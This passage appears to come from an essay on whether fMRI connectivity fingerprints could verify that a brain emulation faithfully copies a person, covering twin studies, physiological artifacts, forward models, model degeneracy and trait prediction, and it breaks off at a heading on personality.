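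Identification also gets harder as the database grows, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Suppose each stranger independently has a one in a thousand chance of matching a scan better than its owner does. In a database of N people, the scan is then matched to its owner with probability 0.999^(N − 1), which is 99 percent for 15 people, 91 percent for 100 and 67 percent for 400, even though the scans are equally good. Real strangers' chances are not independent, but the EEG study's test was still easy because it included only 15 people. Verification avoids this problem because it compares the scan with only one person's.

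### Identical twins

If an emulation closely matches a person, part of the reason could be that it comes from a brain with that person's genes. Identical twins show how much resemblance to expect from shared genes and upbringing alone. Ribeiro, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks*, used scans of 380 twins from the Human Connectome Project. Matching each scan to the most similar one in the usual way identified the right person 97.8 percent of the time. When the researchers excluded each person's own scans, the best match was the person's twin 57 percent of the time for identical twins and 9 percent of the time for fraternal twins. When they shuffled the twin pairs at random, the rate never exceeded 1.6 percent.

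*Cognitive-Behavioral Predictors of Individual Variability of Functional Connectivity in Healthy Young Adults* reports a similar ordering. Its 119 pairs of identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins or ordinary siblings, who were more alike than random pairs. Similarity did not differ between fraternal twins and ordinary siblings, as expected, since both share about half of the genes that vary between people.

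Ribeiro and colleagues also estimated heritability, the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences. They split the variance of each edge into three parts:

variance = A + C + E

A is the part of the variance due to genes, C is the part due to the environment twins share, and E is everything else. The estimates come from comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins. The genetic share ranged from 0.20 in a network of deep brain regions and the cerebellum to 0.37 in one of the visual networks. These figures probably understate the influence of genes on the lasting pattern, because E includes measurement noise. If noise made up half of an edge's variance, its heritability could not exceed 0.5 even if genes determined all the rest.

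Every person's twin was also in the database, but the person's own scan was nearly always the better match, so the fingerprint must contain something individual that genes do not determine. Yet a twin's scan still resembles the person's more than several hundred strangers' scans do, even though the twin has different memories, different friends and often a different character. If an emulation matched the reference scans only as well as an identical twin would, the match would be no evidence that the copying had preserved anything acquired in life. Few people have a twin available for comparison, but scans of other people's twins would show roughly what score to expect.

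### Head motion, breathing and heartbeat

At least half of the spontaneous BOLD signal is unrelated to ongoing neural activity, according to an estimate cited in *Physiological and motion signatures in static and time-varying functional connectivity* (Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and Mitsis, 2021). Blood flow changes with heart rate and blood carbon dioxide levels, and each heartbeat makes the brain tissue pulse slightly. The chest movements of breathing disturb the scanner's magnetic field, which can look like head movement even when the head is still.

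People have characteristic ways of breathing and fidgeting, so the resulting artifacts could help identify them. Xifra-Porxas and colleagues tested how well these artifacts alone could do so. They used data from 392 people in the Human Connectome Project, each with four resting scans and good recordings from a pulse sensor on the finger and a belt around the chest. For each brain region, they kept the part of the signal they could predict from head motion, breathing or heartbeat and replaced the rest with random noise. They then ran the usual identification procedure on this data, which, as far as the researchers knew, contained no brain activity.

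The artifacts identified people up to 40 percent of the time, while guessing would be right about 1 time in 400. Breathing movements identified people much more accurately when both scans used the same phase encoding, a scanner setting that determines the direction in which the image distorts, so the method was partly recognizing a combination of person and scanner setting. Slow changes in blood flow that follow heart rate and breathing identified people regardless of the setting. Xifra-Porxas and colleagues think these changes may reflect the individual layout of the blood vessels.

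Real brain data did much better, with accuracies between 52 and 99 percent depending on how the researchers cleaned it. Removing the artifacts made people easier to identify, when it should have made them harder to identify if the artifacts were responsible for most of the fingerprint. Identification was most accurate after removing patterns found in the white matter, the wiring beneath the cortex, where the signal is mostly non-neural. This method was also the most effective overall at reducing the artifacts.

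This is good evidence that a large part of the fingerprint is neural, but it does not show that cleaning removes everything else. None of the methods completely removed the effects of head motion. Cleaning also works mainly by subtracting fluctuations, so it could raise accuracy by removing those that differ from day to day while leaving some steady effect of a person's blood vessels. For example, if one region has unusually responsive vessels, its neural activity will stand out more from the noise, and its correlations with other regions will be stronger in every scan of that person.

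### When a border looks like a connection

A person's anatomy can also produce what looks like coupling between regions. Software stretches each brain scan to fit a standard shape, then applies the same atlas to everyone. But the borders of functional areas differ from person to person, and stretching does not line them all up. An atlas region that lies entirely inside one area in most people may include part of the neighboring area in someone else.

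Imagine two neighboring areas, P and Q, whose signals p and q are equally strong and completely uncorrelated. In a typical brain, the first atlas region covers only P, and a second one covers only Q, so the edge between them is zero. In Ana's brain, the border lies a little further over, and 30 percent of the first region falls on Q. Its average signal is then 0.7p + 0.3q, and its correlation with q is

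0.3 / √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.39

Ana appears to have a fairly strong connection that most people lack, although P and Q are just as independent in her brain as in anyone else's. This apparent connection will show up in every scan because the border does not move from day to day. Xifra-Porxas and colleagues acknowledge that differences in where functional areas are located could help explain why even well-cleaned data identify people so reliably. In the paper on fingerprints across the lifespan, how well people's scans matched each other was also related to the volume of particular brain regions.

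Differences like these are real features of a person's brain, unlike head motion, but they are a problem for the check because reproducing them in an emulation takes almost no extra work. The microscope images show where the neurons are, so an emulation can have its borders in the right places even if its synapse strengths are badly wrong.

### Local measures and the breath-holding test

Connectivity might not be the best fingerprint that functional MRI can provide. Larabi, Gell and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially localized fMRI metrics as predictive and highly distinct state-independent fingerprints*, compared it with three measures of activity inside each region. Regional homogeneity measures how closely the signals from the small cubes of the image within a region rise and fall together. The amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations, or ALFF, measures how strong the slow fluctuations are.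 Fractional ALFF divides this by the strength of fluctuations at all frequencies. Each measure gives one number per region, while connectivity gives one per pair of regions.

They used scans of 399 unrelated people from the Human Connectome Project. Each person was scanned nine times within two days, twice at rest and seven times during tasks. Their main atlas consisted of 264 spheres, each with a radius of 3 millimeters. They also tried other atlases, including the Yale group's, whose 268 regions are much larger. The table gives identification accuracy in percent. Its last column comes from a separate experiment with 450 other people.

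| Measure | Rest and rest, small spheres | Different conditions, small spheres | Different conditions, Yale atlas | Rest and breath-holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional homogeneity | 100 | 100 | 67 | 87 |
| ALFF | 100 | 96 | 77 | 99 |
| Fractional ALFF | 100 | 92 | 35 | 44 |
| Functional connectivity | 100 | 84 | 51 | 72 |

Every measure identified everyone correctly from two resting scans. When people did something different in each scan, the local measures were 92 to 100 percent accurate and connectivity was 84 percent accurate. Larabi and colleagues suggest that connectivity depends more than the local measures on what the person is doing. This fits with *Individual Variability and Test-Retest Reliability Revealed by Ten Repeated Resting-State Brain Scans*, which reports that global measures varied more than local ones in 30 people scanned over a month.

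But connectivity did poorly partly because 264 regions produce 34,716 edges, many of them noisy. When Larabi and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress these edges to 264 numbers, accuracy across conditions rose from 84 to 99 percent, higher than two of the local measures. The ranking also changed with the atlas. With the larger regions of the Yale atlas, all four measures did much worse, and connectivity beat fractional ALFF. The results therefore don't show that local activity is inherently more individual than connectivity.

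Another of their experiments is closer to what a tester of emulations would have to do. They trained a classifier to decide whether two scans came from the same person, allowing "no match" as an answer. All the training pairs were resting scans, and the test used people who were not in the training data. When the classifier used only the correlation between two lists of edges, it rejected almost every pair, including those from the same person. When it used the difference at each edge, it accepted many pairs from the same person but also many from different people. The local measures did better. Connectivity did worst when one scan was at rest and the other was during a task, so a rule learned from resting scans may be useless for checking an emulation that is doing something else.

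Larabi and colleagues used the breath-holding experiment to test how much the blood vessels contribute to the fingerprint. Holding one's breath raises carbon dioxide in the blood, which increases blood flow throughout the brain, so the signal during these periods depends heavily on how a person's vessels respond. They built fingerprints from the breath-holding periods alone and tried to match them to resting scans. They reasoned that if the resting fingerprint were purely neural, it should not be so easy to match to a signal with such a large contribution from the vessels. ALFF still identified 99 percent of people, and connectivity identified 72 percent.

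The weakness of this argument is that neurons keep working while a person holds their breath. A match could come from the vessels, from neural activity that continues in both conditions, or from both. Larabi and colleagues accept that their results cannot separate the two. It would have helped to compare each person's resting scan with an equally long scan during a task that does not affect the blood as breath-holding does. If the breath-holding scans matched the resting scans at least as well as the task scans did, the change in blood flow would seem to do the fingerprint little harm, but we still would not know how much of the match was vascular.

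They also say that regional homogeneity may be especially sensitive to the shape of the brain and to errors in aligning it with the atlas. The measure that identifies living people best could therefore be a poor one for checking an emulation. Any stable feature, including folds and blood vessels, can help identify a person, but checking an emulation requires measuring the parts that make up the person's mind.

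### What a copy would lose and gain

An emulation has no skull, blood or scanner unless the modelers add them, and adding blood flow is itself difficult. Its measured pattern would therefore lack their contribution to a living person's scans, which could mislead a tester.

Suppose that the variance in how far a person's edges differ from the population average comes from four sources, which are neural coupling (40 percent), blood vessels, breathing and head motion (15 percent together), the position of functional areas (15 percent), and noise and passing states (30 percent). These shares are invented, and the example treats the sources as independent for simplicity.

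Two scans of the living person have everything in common except the noise, so they correlate at 0.70. A perfect emulation without a body shares only the neural coupling and the position of the areas with the reference scan, or 0.55 of its variance. The emulation's own variance is 0.85, if it is as noisy as a person, so the correlation is

0.55 / √(1 × 0.85) = 0.60

A tester who expected 0.70 might conclude that the copying had gone slightly wrong, when nothing had.

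A bad emulation might have the areas in the right places but give every connection the population-average strength. If it shares a variance of only 0.15 with the reference scan and has a total variance of 0.45, the correlation is 0.15 / √0.45 = 0.22. That is far below 0.60, but strangers' scans would average about zero on this scale, so an identification test would probably still pick out the right person, even though the emulation had none of that person's individual coupling.

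Both errors are easier to avoid if the person plans ahead. Xifra-Porxas and colleagues started with pulse and breathing recordings from about 1,000 people but kept only 392, largely because many of the recordings were too poor to use. Someone making reference scans should insist on good pulse and breathing recordings, so that a tester can estimate what the body contributed and remove it. The tester could also build a version of the emulation with the right anatomy but average connections, and measure how well it matches the person. Only the amount by which the real emulation matches better than this version would be evidence that the copying had captured the person's own neural coupling.

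## Producing a scan-like signal from an emulation

An emulation has no blood to scan. It outputs simulated voltages and synaptic currents, which a tester cannot compare directly with edges derived from MRI scans. The tester first needs a forward model, which uses the simulated neural activity to calculate what a scanner would have recorded. Linssen and Koene mention that builders of an emulation might leave out the regulation of blood flow, since its effects on behavior may be very hard to detect. The check would still be possible, because a forward model can run afterwards on saved activity. But the calculation depends on many assumptions, and a wrong one can make a good copy fail the check or let a bad one pass.

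### Setting up the recording

The tester has to decide what the emulated person is doing and sensing during the scan. A living person in a resting scan lies in a narrow tube, hears loud banging and often looks at a small cross. An emulation with no sensory input would be in a condition that no reference scan covers, and its edges might differ from the person's even if the copy were perfect. A better option would be to give the emulation a simulated body lying still, with the same noise and cross. People also tend to get drowsy in scanners, which changes their connectivity, while an emulation might stay alert.

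Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation could run faster or slower than real time, so the tester has to space the frames in simulated seconds.

The next task is to divide the emulated brain into cubes as large as the scanner's and add up the activity in each one. Modelers usually add up synaptic activity and not spikes, because the BOLD signal follows the input and local processing in a piece of tissue more closely than its output. The total for one cube at time t might be

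z(t) = (sum of excitatory synaptic activity) + w × (sum of inhibitory synaptic activity)

where w sets how much inhibition counts. Domhof (2022), a doctoral thesis on whole-brain models, includes a model in which only the excitatory population drives blood flow, so w is zero. If inhibition does affect blood flow in the living brain, this choice would create a mismatch wherever inhibition is strong. It could also hide a fault in the inhibitory synapses, provided that excitatory activity stayed about the same.

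### From activity to blood oxygen

The simplest way to turn z into a BOLD signal is convolution with a hemodynamic response, h, which is the signal that follows a very brief burst of activity:

BOLD(t) = Σ_s h(s) × z(t − s)

The signal at any moment is a weighted sum of the activity over the preceding 20 to 30 seconds, with the most weight on activity about five seconds earlier. Doubling the activity therefore doubles the signal.

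The balloon model is closer to the physiology. It treats the small veins as a balloon that swells when blood enters faster than it leaves. It has four variables: s, the signal that makes the vessels widen; f, the inflow of blood; v, the volume of blood in the veins; and q, the amount of hemoglobin there that has lost its oxygen. At rest s is zero and the others are 1. They change as follows:

ds/dt = z − κs − γ(f − 1)

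df/dt = s

τ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

τ dq/dt = f × E(f)/ρ − v^(1/α) × q/v, where E(f) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/f)

Neural activity increases s, which increases the inflow, while the terms with κ and γ pull both back toward rest. The volume grows when inflow exceeds outflow, v^(1/α). E(f) is the share of its oxygen that the blood gives up. This share falls when blood flows faster, so extra flow washes out deoxygenated hemoglobin and q drops. The signal is then

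BOLD = V₀ × [7ρ(1 − q) + 2(1 − q/v) + (2ρ − 0.2)(1 − v)]

Typical values are κ = 0.65 and γ = 0.41 (with time in seconds), τ = 0.98 seconds for blood to pass through, α = 0.32 for the stiffness of the veins, ρ = 0.34 for the share of oxygen extracted at rest, and V₀ = 0.02 for the share of the tissue that is venous blood. With these values, a lasting 50 percent increase in blood flow raises the signal by about 1.9 percent. Doubling that increase to 100 percent raises the signal by only 3.0 percent, whereas convolution would double the response to 3.8 percent.

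*Toward Personalized Neuroscience* (Barkhau, Pellengahr and colleagues, 2025) uses the balloon model with fixed blood-flow parameters, as is common. But blood vessels differ between people and between parts of the brain. Suppose two regions have identical neural activity, fluctuating once every 20 seconds, but the blood in one responds two seconds later. Their BOLD signals correlate at cos(2π × 2/20) = 0.81. A forward model with the same delay everywhere would give a correlation of 1, even if the emulation's neurons were exactly right.

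If a tester instead gave each region its own values and adjusted them until the emulation matched the reference scan, the adjustments might well cancel out a real fault, because 300 regions with five parameters each (κ, γ, τ, α and ρ) would give the tester 1,500 numbers to adjust. It would be safer to estimate each region's blood response from a separate breath-holding scan of the living person and fix the values before the comparison.

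No choice of parameters can recover fast timing from the BOLD signal. In Domhof's model, simulated neurons oscillate about ten times a second, but the BOLD signal changes mostly over ten seconds or more. Errors of tens of milliseconds in the timing of every spike might greatly affect an emulation's thinking but would hardly change the simulated scan.

### Noise, regions and correlations

A real scan contains noise from the scanner and the body. The tester can add similar noise to the emulation's signal or leave it clean, but a clean signal makes the comparison too easy to pass. Suppose two scans of a living person correlate at 0.70, and only noise and passing states keep them from correlating at 1. If the tester removed both from the emulation's signal by averaging many long runs, a perfect copy should correlate with a reference scan at √0.70 ≈ 0.84. A copy that scored 0.70 would then look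 as good as the living person, even though a fault had lowered its score by a sixth.

If the tester adds noise, it must not come from the reference scan. Noise copied from that scan would carry some of the person's own pattern, which would improve the match without the emulation being any more accurate.

The tester then averages the cubes' signals within each region. Preserving and slicing a brain shrinks and distorts it, so someone has to work out where each simulated neuron would have been in the living head. Errors here can create false connections, as a misaligned atlas does. The emulation's signals also need the same cleaning as the reference scan. Barkhau and colleagues, for example, keep only fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz, and filtering only the scan or only the emulation this way would make the two less comparable.

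Finally, the tester correlates every pair of regions. The correlation doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so reversing the recording or shuffling its frames leaves every edge unchanged. A copy whose brain passed through the right states in the wrong order could therefore have a perfect fingerprint.

### Models fitted to individual people

Researchers already run forward models on much simpler simulations called whole-brain models. A typical one represents each brain region with one or two equations instead of millions of neurons. The connections between regions come from diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibers in a living person by tracking how water moves along them. Researchers simulate some minutes of activity, calculate the functional connectivity, and adjust the model's parameters until the simulated connectivity resembles the person's real connectivity as closely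 as possible.

Barkhau and colleagues simulated 1,444 resting scans from 953 people, using a model with 219 brain regions. Each region had an excitatory and an inhibitory population. In the simplest version, four parameters set the strength of the connections for the whole brain. A second version let three of them vary by region, for a total of 658 parameters. The largest version adjusted the strength of every connection between regions, for a total of 23,875 parameters. They then tested whether each simulation resembled its own scan more than any other scan.

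| Compared with the real scan | Variance explained (%) | Right scan identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical connections, no model | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| Model with 4 parameters | 4.1 | 0.14 |
| Model with 658 parameters | 19.2 | 25.9 |
| Model with 23,875 parameters | 56.6 | 99.8 |
| Average connectivity of the whole group | 37.2 | – |
| Same person's scan, two years apart | 31.3 | – |

Guessing would be right 0.07 percent of the time, so the four-parameter model contained almost nothing specific to the individual. The largest model scored 99.8 percent, but it had four more adjustable parameters than the 23,871 edges between the 219 regions it had to match. Barkhau and colleagues also tested each simulation on the same scan they had fitted it to. The score is therefore evidence that the model could fit the pattern in a scan, but not that it had captured how that person's brain works.

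The last two rows also show that a high correlation with a reference scan can come entirely from features most people share. The group average resembled a typical person's scan more closely than that person's own scan from two years earlier or later did, probably because averaging removes noise and each scan lasted only eight minutes. Because the average is the same for everyone, it cannot identify anybody. The 658-parameter model explained only about half as much variance as the average, yet it found the right scan a quarter of the time. A tester would therefore do well to subtract the population average from both lists before correlating them.

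Domhof's thesis includes a stricter test, which compared simulations with scans of the same person that were not used to fit the model. It used data from 200 people in the Human Connectome Project, with four resting scans each, eight atlases and six kinds of model, most with only two adjustable parameters. Simulations of the same person were often easy to match to each other, sometimes easier than real scans were. But when Domhof matched simulations to real scans, accuracy was low. Models that fitted the data better also tended to be less specific to the person.

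The simulations probably matched each other so well because they shared parameters. In the most recognizable models, each brain region had its own natural frequency, which Domhof estimated from all four of a person's scans together and used in every simulation of that person. An emulation might be just as consistent from one run to the next, and easy to tell apart from other emulations, without resembling the person it came from.

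*Stable individualized brain computing model informed by spatiotemporal co-activity patterns* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports much closer matches for some other models. Two models that took their connections from anatomy reached correlations of 0.46 and 0.56 with real connectivity. Models that used functional data, with or without anatomy, reached 0.82 to 0.87. These included a "digital twin brain", which adds links to the anatomical network, and Yang and colleagues' own model, which scored highest.

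Yang and colleagues derive their model's connection weights from the person's functional MRI recording. They find a pattern of joint activity that is stable across segments of the recording, use it as the wiring, and simulate new activity. The weights correlate at 0.89 with the functional connectivity that the model is supposed to reproduce, so the model's close match to that connectivity is not very surprising. The weights correlate at only 0.26 with the anatomical connections. They contrast this approach with Virtual Brain Twin, which starts from anatomy and has parameters with a clearer biological meaning. Yang and colleagues argue that incomplete anatomical data and few free parameters make anatomy-based models less faithful to individuals.

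A recent result from patients is nearer the lower end of the range. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease* reports an average correlation of 0.45 between 30 patients' real connectivity and that of their personalized models. The paper calls this high similarity, but it corresponds to only about a fifth of the variance.

### Different wiring, same correlations

Even a perfect match would leave the underlying parameters uncertain, because different parameters can produce nearly the same connectivity. Modelers call this degeneracy. Two regions are enough to show it. Let x₁ and x₂ be their activity, a the strength of the connection from region 2 to region 1, and b the strength of the connection in the other direction:

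dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a x₂ + noise

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b x₁ + noise

If the noise is independent and equally strong in both regions, the correlation between them settles at

r = (a + b) / √[(2 + a² − ab)(2 + b² − ab)]

Connections of 0.5 in both directions between regions 1 and 2 give a correlation of 0.5. So does a single connection of 1.41 in either direction. The first brain has a loop and the other two send signals in opposite directions, but a table of correlations would be the same for all three. The formula does not include the strength of the noise.

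In *Exploring dynamical whole-brain models in high-dimensional parameter spaces*, Wischnewski, Jarre and colleagues (2025) modeled the brains of 272 people as networks of about 100 oscillators, one per region, whose rhythms stand in directly for the BOLD signal. Adjusting every region's natural frequency, along with the overall coupling, delay and noise, improved the match considerably and in one case doubled it. They repeated the fitting 30 times for each person from random starting points.

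The quality of the match hardly changed between attempts and the simulated connectivity was fairly consistent, but the parameters varied widely. In one person described in detail, the interquartile range across attempts was about 5 percent of the median for the quality of the match, and on average 90 percent of the median for the frequencies. In some people, the solutions fell into two groups, and regions that were fast in one group tended to be slow in the other.

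The equations probably explain these opposite groups. When signals travel between regions without delay, each oscillator's behavior depends only on its own frequency and on the differences in phase between it and the others. Replacing every frequency f with 0.11 − f, which swaps 0.01 and 0.10 hertz, reverses the sign of all these differences. A region that led now lags by the same amount. Correlation doesn't depend on which region leads, so the connectivity is almost unchanged. In the person described above, more than half of the attempts did settle on a delay of zero.

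Degeneracy is less severe with some other data and methods. *Identification of modulated whole-brain dynamical models from nonstationary electrophysiological data* fitted models to EEG recordings and compared the connection weights from two halves of each person's data. The weights correlated at 0.77 within a person and 0.62 between people. Both halves came from the same session, so some of the agreement may reflect electrode placement, but the weights were not arbitrary. *Phase-dependent stimulation response is shaped by the brain’s dynamic functional connectivity* suggests that fitting models to the brain's responses to stimulation as well as its spontaneous activity could make the parameters easier to estimate. In the two-region example, stimulating region 1 and watching region 2 would show whether a connection ran from 1 to 2.

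### How much comes from smoothness alone

Some apparent network organization may have an even simpler source. In *Functional brain networks reflect spatial and temporal autocorrelation* (2023), Shinn and colleagues generated artificial signals that matched each person's functional MRI signals in two basic properties. These were temporal autocorrelation, the tendency of a region's signal to stay close to its recent value, and spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby regions to have similar signals. The artificial signals reproduced nearly all of the reliable differences between people in common measures of network topology, such as how tightly the network clusters.

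Temporal autocorrelation affects these measures because slow signals produce larger correlations by chance. If a scanner records 1,200 frames of two unrelated regions, the measured correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.03 when successive frames are independent. It typically differs by about 0.09 when each frame correlates at 0.9 with the one before it and that dependence fades steadily over later frames. A person with slower signals will therefore have more strong edges in every scan, even if the particular edges change, and measures that count strong edges will reliably distinguish that person from others.

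This result concerns summaries of the network, not the full list of edges, so it does not show that a connectivity fingerprint reflects only smoothness. Some evidence also suggests that the signals contain more than smoothness. In *Forecasting brain activity based on models of spatiotemporal brain dynamics*, models predicted BOLD signals better when they included information exchange between anatomically connected regions. Still, an emulation could pass a comparison of topology just because its signals were about as smooth as the person's. A tester could check for this by running the same comparison on artificial signals of similar smoothness.

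None of these models contains anyone's memories. A network of 100 oscillators cannot store childhood memories or a language, but after fitting it can match a person's scan moderately well, and models with more parameters can match it closely. An emulation with badly damaged memories could presumably match at least as well.

The comparison is a little unfair to emulations, however, because researchers fitted these models to the scans, whereas an emulation built entirely from preserved tissue would not have been. The anatomical connections in Barkhau and colleagues' data identified the right scan no better than chance, although diffusion MRI maps connections far more coarsely than an electron microscope does. If an emulation predicted its original's individual pattern without being tuned to the scans, that would be much better evidence than a fitted model's match, even if the correlation were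 lower.

### When the simulation steps are too long

Some technical faults affect so many neurons at once that they might show up in a scan-like signal. A digital computer simulates time in small steps rather than continuously. Linssen and Koene note that modelers often choose the step length by rule of thumb, and that halving it typically doubles the computation. Someone paying for an emulation by the hour would have a reason to prefer long steps.

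Time steps that are too long can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. Suppose one neuron should fire at 3.1 milliseconds and another at 3.7. In a simple simulation with one-millisecond steps, both fire at 4. A third neuron that receives signals from both now gets them at the same moment, which makes it more likely to fire. Other neurons with similar inputs will fire in the same step, so the error can spread through the network.

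Adding up the activity in a cube conceals faults in single neurons but magnifies synchrony. If N neurons each fluctuate with variance σ² and every pair correlates at c, the variance of their sum is

Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)c]

For 100,000 neurons, raising c from zero to 0.0001 makes the variance 11 times as large. A correlation that small would be very hard to detect in any one pair of neurons.

It is less certain that the fault would survive the rest of the forward model. The blood response smooths away fluctuations that last only milliseconds, so synchrony would show in the simulated BOLD signal only if it also changed slower activity, for example by raising average firing rates or producing bursts that came and went over several seconds. Even then, correlating the regions' signals would remove any change in the size of their fluctuations. A tester looking for this fault should therefore compare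 the size of the fluctuations in each region, as well as the average edge and the fingerprint.

A more direct test needs no scan. Artificial synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, so the tester can briefly run the emulation with steps half as long and see whether the neurons become less synchronized. The reference scan would be more useful for faults nobody had thought to look for. It might reveal a problem with the emulation's large-scale activity, but the tester would still have to work out whether the fault lay in the emulation or the forward model.

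## What connectivity says about personality and ability

Even a model without any memories can match a person's scan moderately well, so it is unclear how closely the fingerprint is related to personality and ability. If the relationship is close, a mismatch between an emulation and its reference scan might show how the copy had changed, for example that it had become more anxious or worse at reasoning. Researchers have tested the relationship in living people through trait prediction, which means trying to predict people's scores on tests and questionnaires from their edges.

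### From edges to a predicted score

A common method is connectome-based predictive modeling. Researchers divide a group of people into a training set and a test set. For every edge, they calculate how strongly it correlates with the score across the people in the training set. They keep the edges that pass a threshold, often p < 0.01, which means that a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. They then add up each person's selected edges and fit a straight line:

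S = sum of the selected edges

predicted score = a + b × S

The researchers add up the edges that get weaker as the score rises separately, and fit a separate line to that sum. Finally, they calculate S for each person in the test set from the same edges, predict the person's score using the same values of a and b, and check how well the predicted scores correlate with the real ones. For example, if a is 76, b is 0.4 and Ana's selected edges add up to 62, her predicted score is 76 + 0.4 × 62 = 100.8.

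Testing on new people is essential because there are so many edges. With 35,778 edges and a threshold of 1 percent, about 358 would pass by chance even if connectivity had nothing to do with the score. These edges would appear to predict the score very well in the training set, because researchers picked them for fitting those people's scores, but they would not predict it in anyone else. To use all their data, researchers usually repeat the procedure until everyone has been in the test set.

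The Yale study that identified 126 people from their scans was also the first well-known study to predict a trait from connectivity. Finn and colleagues predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which the Human Connectome Project measures with a 24-item test in which people complete visual patterns. The networks that best identified people also best predicted their scores. This made it seem that the connections that distinguish a person also shape how that person thinks.

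### Edges that identify people and edges that predict scores

The Yale group compared whole networks, but two sets of edges can lie in the same network without sharing any edges. In *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems*, Mantwill, Gell and colleagues (2022) compared individual edges. They used 339 unrelated people from the Human Connectome Project and followed the Yale group's methods closely, including its atlas of 268 regions. They identified about 97 percent of the people correctly and predicted 12 of 30 psychological and physical measures better than chance.

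They then took the 358 edges that were best for identifying people, the top 1 percent, and counted how many were also predictive. An edge counted as predictive if it passed the threshold in at least 80 percent of the training sets. The table shows four of the 12 measures. Its last column gives the average overlap in randomized versions of the data.

| Measure | Correlation of predicted and real scores | Predictive edges | Also among the 358 identifying edges | Expected by chance |
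|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.22 | 185 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Language comprehension | 0.19 | 140 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reading | 0.19 | 133 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Grip strength | 0.44 | 785 | 1 | 6.6 |

The overlap was no greater than chance for any of the 12 measures. At the level of networks, Mantwill and colleagues found the resemblance that the Yale group had reported only when they looked at edges within each network. It disappeared when they included edges between networks. They also tried and failed to predict fluid intelligence, language comprehension and grip strength directly from the identifying edges. They found the same lack of overlap with three other atlases and with a different prediction algorithm.

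Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. About 179 edges would pass the threshold in the positive direction by chance alone, so many of the 185 edges for fluid intelligence may be false positives, and a set of mostly random edges would overlap with anything at chance level. The attempt to predict scores from the identifying edges may also have been too crude. If some of these edges strengthen with intelligence and others weaken, adding them together would cancel out much of the information. The result for grip strength is more convincing, because 785 edges is far more than chance would produce and only one of them was among the identifying edges. (Grip strength differs a lot between men and women, so that model may partly have been predicting sex.)

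The edges that identify people probably differ from those that predict scores because any stable difference between people can help identify them, including how the cortex folds or where the borders of functional areas lie, while an edge helps predict a particular score only if it varies with that score. Mantwill and colleagues found that 286 of the 358 identifying edges were among the 5 percent that varied most between people, while the predictive edges varied only moderately.

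Finn and Rosenberg compare the uninformative kind of fingerprint to a bar code, which is unique to a product but doesn't describe it. They also note that an identification test may confuse two people whose scans are similar because both are cheerful, even though the scans contain useful information about mood. They cite a study in which an edge's reliability had almost no correlation (0.05) with its relevance to fluid intelligence. But the evidence is mixed, as they also cite studies in which better fingerprinting went along with better prediction, including the one by Amico and Goñi.

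The finding does not mean that predictive edges are the same in everyone, since nearly every edge helps a little with identification. It means that the edges with the most influence on whether two scans match are mostly not the ones known to be related to ability. This is probably the most serious difficulty for using a fingerprint to check an emulation. Suppose that two scans of a living person correlate at 0.70 after the tester has subtracted the population average, and that a copy is perfect except that its 185 predictive edges for fluid intelligence have random values. Those edges are 0.5 percent of the list, so if they vary as much as the others, the correlation would fall from 0.70 to

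0.70 × (1 − 185/35,778) = 0.696

An ordinary repeat scan could easily differ by more than that. A copy could also wrongly fail the check because of differences in edges that have no known link to how the person thinks or behaves.

A tester could give more weight to the predictive edges. But an edge can correlate with intelligence without contributing to it, and the number of edges that contribute may be very different from 185.

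### What a correlation of 0.22 is worth

Intelligence tests usually have a standard deviation of 15 points. If predicted and real scores correlate at r, and the relationship is a straight line, the standard deviation of the real scores among people with the same predicted score is

15 × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.22, the standard deviation of the prediction error is 14.6 points, compared with 15 without the scan. Seeing the scan therefore barely reduces uncertainty about a person's score. If two people are chosen at random, the one with the higher predicted score will actually score higher about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

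Detecting a change in intelligence from connectivity is harder. A difference of 15 points in real scores goes with an average difference of only r² × 15 = 0.7 points in predicted scores. If copying lowered someone's intelligence score by 15 points, and changes within a person followed the same pattern as differences between people, the predicted score would fall by less than a point, so it would be far easier to detect the loss by giving the emulation an intelligence test.

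Other studies have had more success. *Choosing explanation over performance* reports correlations of 0.31 for general intelligence, 0.27 for crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary) and 0.20 for fluid intelligence in 610 people. *Transdiagnostic connectome signatures from resting-state fMRI predict individual-level intellectual capacity* reports 0.56 for IQ in 1,721 people from several diagnostic groups. That sample may well include a wider range of ability, which makes differences easier to predict. Even a correlation of 0.56 only reduces the uncertainty about a person's IQ from a standard deviation of 15 points to 12.4. Halving it would require a correlation of 0.87.

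Averaging the signal within each region may discard some of the relevant information. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* used scans of 876 people and found that detailed patterns of connectivity within regions predicted intelligence better than the usual region-by-region edges. This is a reason to keep reference scans at full resolution, not just the list of edges.

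Physical connections may also be informative. In *Mapping brain–behavior networks using functional and structural connectome fingerprinting*, Lin, Baete and colleagues (2020) predicted scores on a vocabulary test in 144 people. The predictions correlated with real scores at 0.28 when based on functional connectivity and at 0.27 when based on the fiber bundles that diffusion MRI traces. An emulation's builders would copy physical connections in much finer detail, so a trait that depends on those connections might survive copying even if the simulated activity was somewhat wrong.

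Shared genes can also produce a correct prediction, just as they can make two people's fingerprints similar. *Genetic contribution to intrinsic functional connectivity underlying general intelligence* reports that one identical twin's connectivity could predict the other's intelligence, but that this did not work for fraternal twins.

These models also rely on patterns typical of a group. Greene (2024), in *Brain-phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, argues that they fail for people who don't fit those patterns. A person with an unusual combination of traits might get a badly wrong prediction from a good scan, and so would a faithful emulation of that person. The tester should therefore compare the emulation's predicted score with the score predicted from the person's own reference scan, not with the person's actual score.

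### Predicting personality

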